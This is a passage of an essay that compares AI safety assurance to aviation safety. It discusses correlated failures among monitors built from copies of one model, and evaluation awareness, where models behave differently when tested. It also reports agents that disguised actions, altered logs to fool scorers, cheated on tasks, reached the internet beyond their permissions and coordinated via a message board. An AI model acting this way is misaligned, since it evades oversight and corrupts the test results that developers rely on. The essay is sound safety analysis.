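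This matters because developers often use one model to monitor another. In the earlier example of layered protection, a model made 300 harmful attempts a day and each of three independent safeguards missed one attempt in 100, so one got through in about nine years. Suppose instead that the three safeguards are copies of one model, and that a tenth of the attempts each one misses also get past the other two. One attempt in 1,000 then gets through, or about one every three days.

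METR's investigators had to rely on a monitor of this kind. They had six days to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents had taken part. It found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had disguised some of its actions, but it missed at least one case the investigators knew about. METR thinks the disguises were mostly too complicated for the model to follow. Another company's model might have missed the same case, but nobody has reported trying one.

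OpenAI had not switched its monitors on for these tests, so the incident does not show that safeguards built from copies fail together. In the later replay, its improved monitors gave ample warning. OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's users get. The copies also behaved differently from one another. Some read the message board and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

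These are good reasons to think that separate safeguards can contain a flaw that every copy shares, but they are OpenAI's own measurements, made with hindsight. The simpler outer guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend have a longer record, since engineers already use similar methods to build critical systems around purchased software of uncertain quality.

A developer could measure how often monitors fail together by planting harmful actions in records and counting how many get past two monitors. If each monitor misses one in 100 and their misses are unrelated, about one planted action in 10,000 should get past both. If a tenth of each monitor's misses are shared, about 11 in 10,000 would. Repeating the trial with monitors from different companies would show whether, and by how much, they share fewer misses.

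### Models can recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, because the text it receives often contains signs of a test, such as invented data or software that responds inconsistently. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Tests on metal can also mislead, as when an early pressure test strengthened the Comet's nose section, but a crack does not behave differently because an inspector is looking for it.

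In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. The following March, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, this is also a governance problem, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about releasing models to such results.

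Newer models show more of it. Anthropic examines the internal activity of its models during automated audits, and a second model scores whether awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from the company's published safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2:

| Model | Audits in which awareness shaped a choice |
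|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave, so readers cannot correct the audit results for this effect.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports a small experiment on a related model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The blogger gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it cut cheating only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task.

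OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, which checked whether they respected warnings. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test understated their success rates by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that the models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of runs in real use.

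Hsu and Arnesen think the models often misunderstood the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning identified the real purpose, but 22.8% of the time when they assumed the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In a further experiment, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially.

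This may also reconcile the two studies. The line added to Fable's task announced a test and also stated that it measured behaviour, which came close to revealing the test's purpose.

The best reply to worries about evaluation awareness is therefore that recognising a test does not necessarily make a model look safer. This is limited comfort for a developer who needs a numerical estimate of a model's safety. If tests always made a model look safer than it is by about the same amount, the developer could add a margin, as engineers do for scatter in fatigue life. It is harder to allow for an error that can go in either direction and that depends on what the model takes the test to be about.

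A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens the rule for choosing how large a flaw to assume. After 10,000 test conversations with no harmful behaviour, a developer would assume that up to three conversations in 10,000 are harmful. If the model recognises 83.7% of the tests and, in the worst case, always behaves well in those, only 1,630 conversations count as evidence, and the assumed flaw rises to about 18 in 10,000. A model may also recognise more tests than its reasoning shows. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning them in its reasoning.

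Agents, unlike airframes, can also interfere with the record of a test. Aloha's inspection records were incomplete, but not because the aircraft had altered them. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its transcripts showed a clear interest in altering their own logs. Their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never a human investigator.

Making tests more realistic helps only for a while. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that a setting that seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, and that models can recognize even simulations built from real conversations. A more durable answer is to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, although they matched cases only approximately. OpenAI says it is starting to track the gap between the two directly.

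Outside checks have also begun. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce announced, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its staff would spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. If results from tests and real use differ by no more than a known amount over several generations of models, developers could again treat a clean test as an inspection with a known detection rate.

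### New models replace old ones within months

Airliners are safe partly because their designs change slowly, which keeps the lessons of past failures relevant. Downer adds in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that each tenfold gain in reliability requires engineers to understand events ten times as rare, until these become too rare for any test or model to include.

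AI developers change their products much faster than aircraft manufacturers do. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack, and by late 2026 Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Knowledge about current models can go out of date within days. One published finding was that models often keep cheating even when a test is obvious, and four days later the Fable experiment showed that Fable 5.2 was an exception.

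The two versions of Fable show that a small change in version number does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Aviation has a milder form of this problem. Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but can never fully define a light modification. For example, Boeing's switch to a stainless steel skin on the 707's tailplane only looked like a light modification.

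AI models have short lives, but this matters less for popular models because they accumulate use very quickly. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each make 2,000 flights a year completes two million flights in a year. A model that handles a million conversations a day reaches that number in two days and 90 million in about three months. If none of those 90 million conversations was harmful, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful conversations was below one in 30 million.

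But the developer would first have to notice every harmful conversation, and the July incident shows how warning signs can be missed. By OpenAI's own account, the first agent left a note for others on 12 May. In late May a team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation after an outage, and the repairs happened to erase the board. The people leading the response did not understand the board's importance. When testing resumed on 8 July, agents rebuilt it the same day. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, ten weeks after the first note, though the warnings about the MD-11's bearings went unheeded for much longer.

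Slower deployment could supply more useful experience. OpenAI cites its limited internal use of the long-running model as evidence for releasing models in stages. If a developer first gave a new model to 1% of its users, and they had 10,000 conversations a day, a month without a harmful one would yield 300,000 conversations and an upper limit of one failure in 100,000 conversations. That limit is 30 times stricter than the one from 10,000 test conversations, and it comes from real use, where models less often suspect a test.

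The size of the next stage then matters. If the developer expands to ten times as many users, the following month could still bring up to 30 harmful conversations. That may be acceptable when each one does limited harm that staff can put right, but not when a single failure could be irreversible, because releasing slowly does not make such a failure safe to learn from. Stages also need to last longer than the tasks users set, since a fault that appears only after days of continuous work will not show up in short conversations.

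An AI developer that delays work for safety may fall behind its competitors. After the July attack, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, and said the work had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Airliner manufacturers also compete, but according to Downer they were willing to give up innovations that promised a competitive advantage.

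It is still unclear how much experience with one model applies to its successor. Developers could find out by recording every kind of failure they see, rerunning those cases on each new version, and counting the new kinds of failure that appear in its first million conversations of real use. If that count falls from one version to the next while users' tasks stay about as difficult, experience is accumulating as it did for airliners. If the count returns to its old level with each release, developers should not treat the previous version's track record as evidence that the new one is safe.
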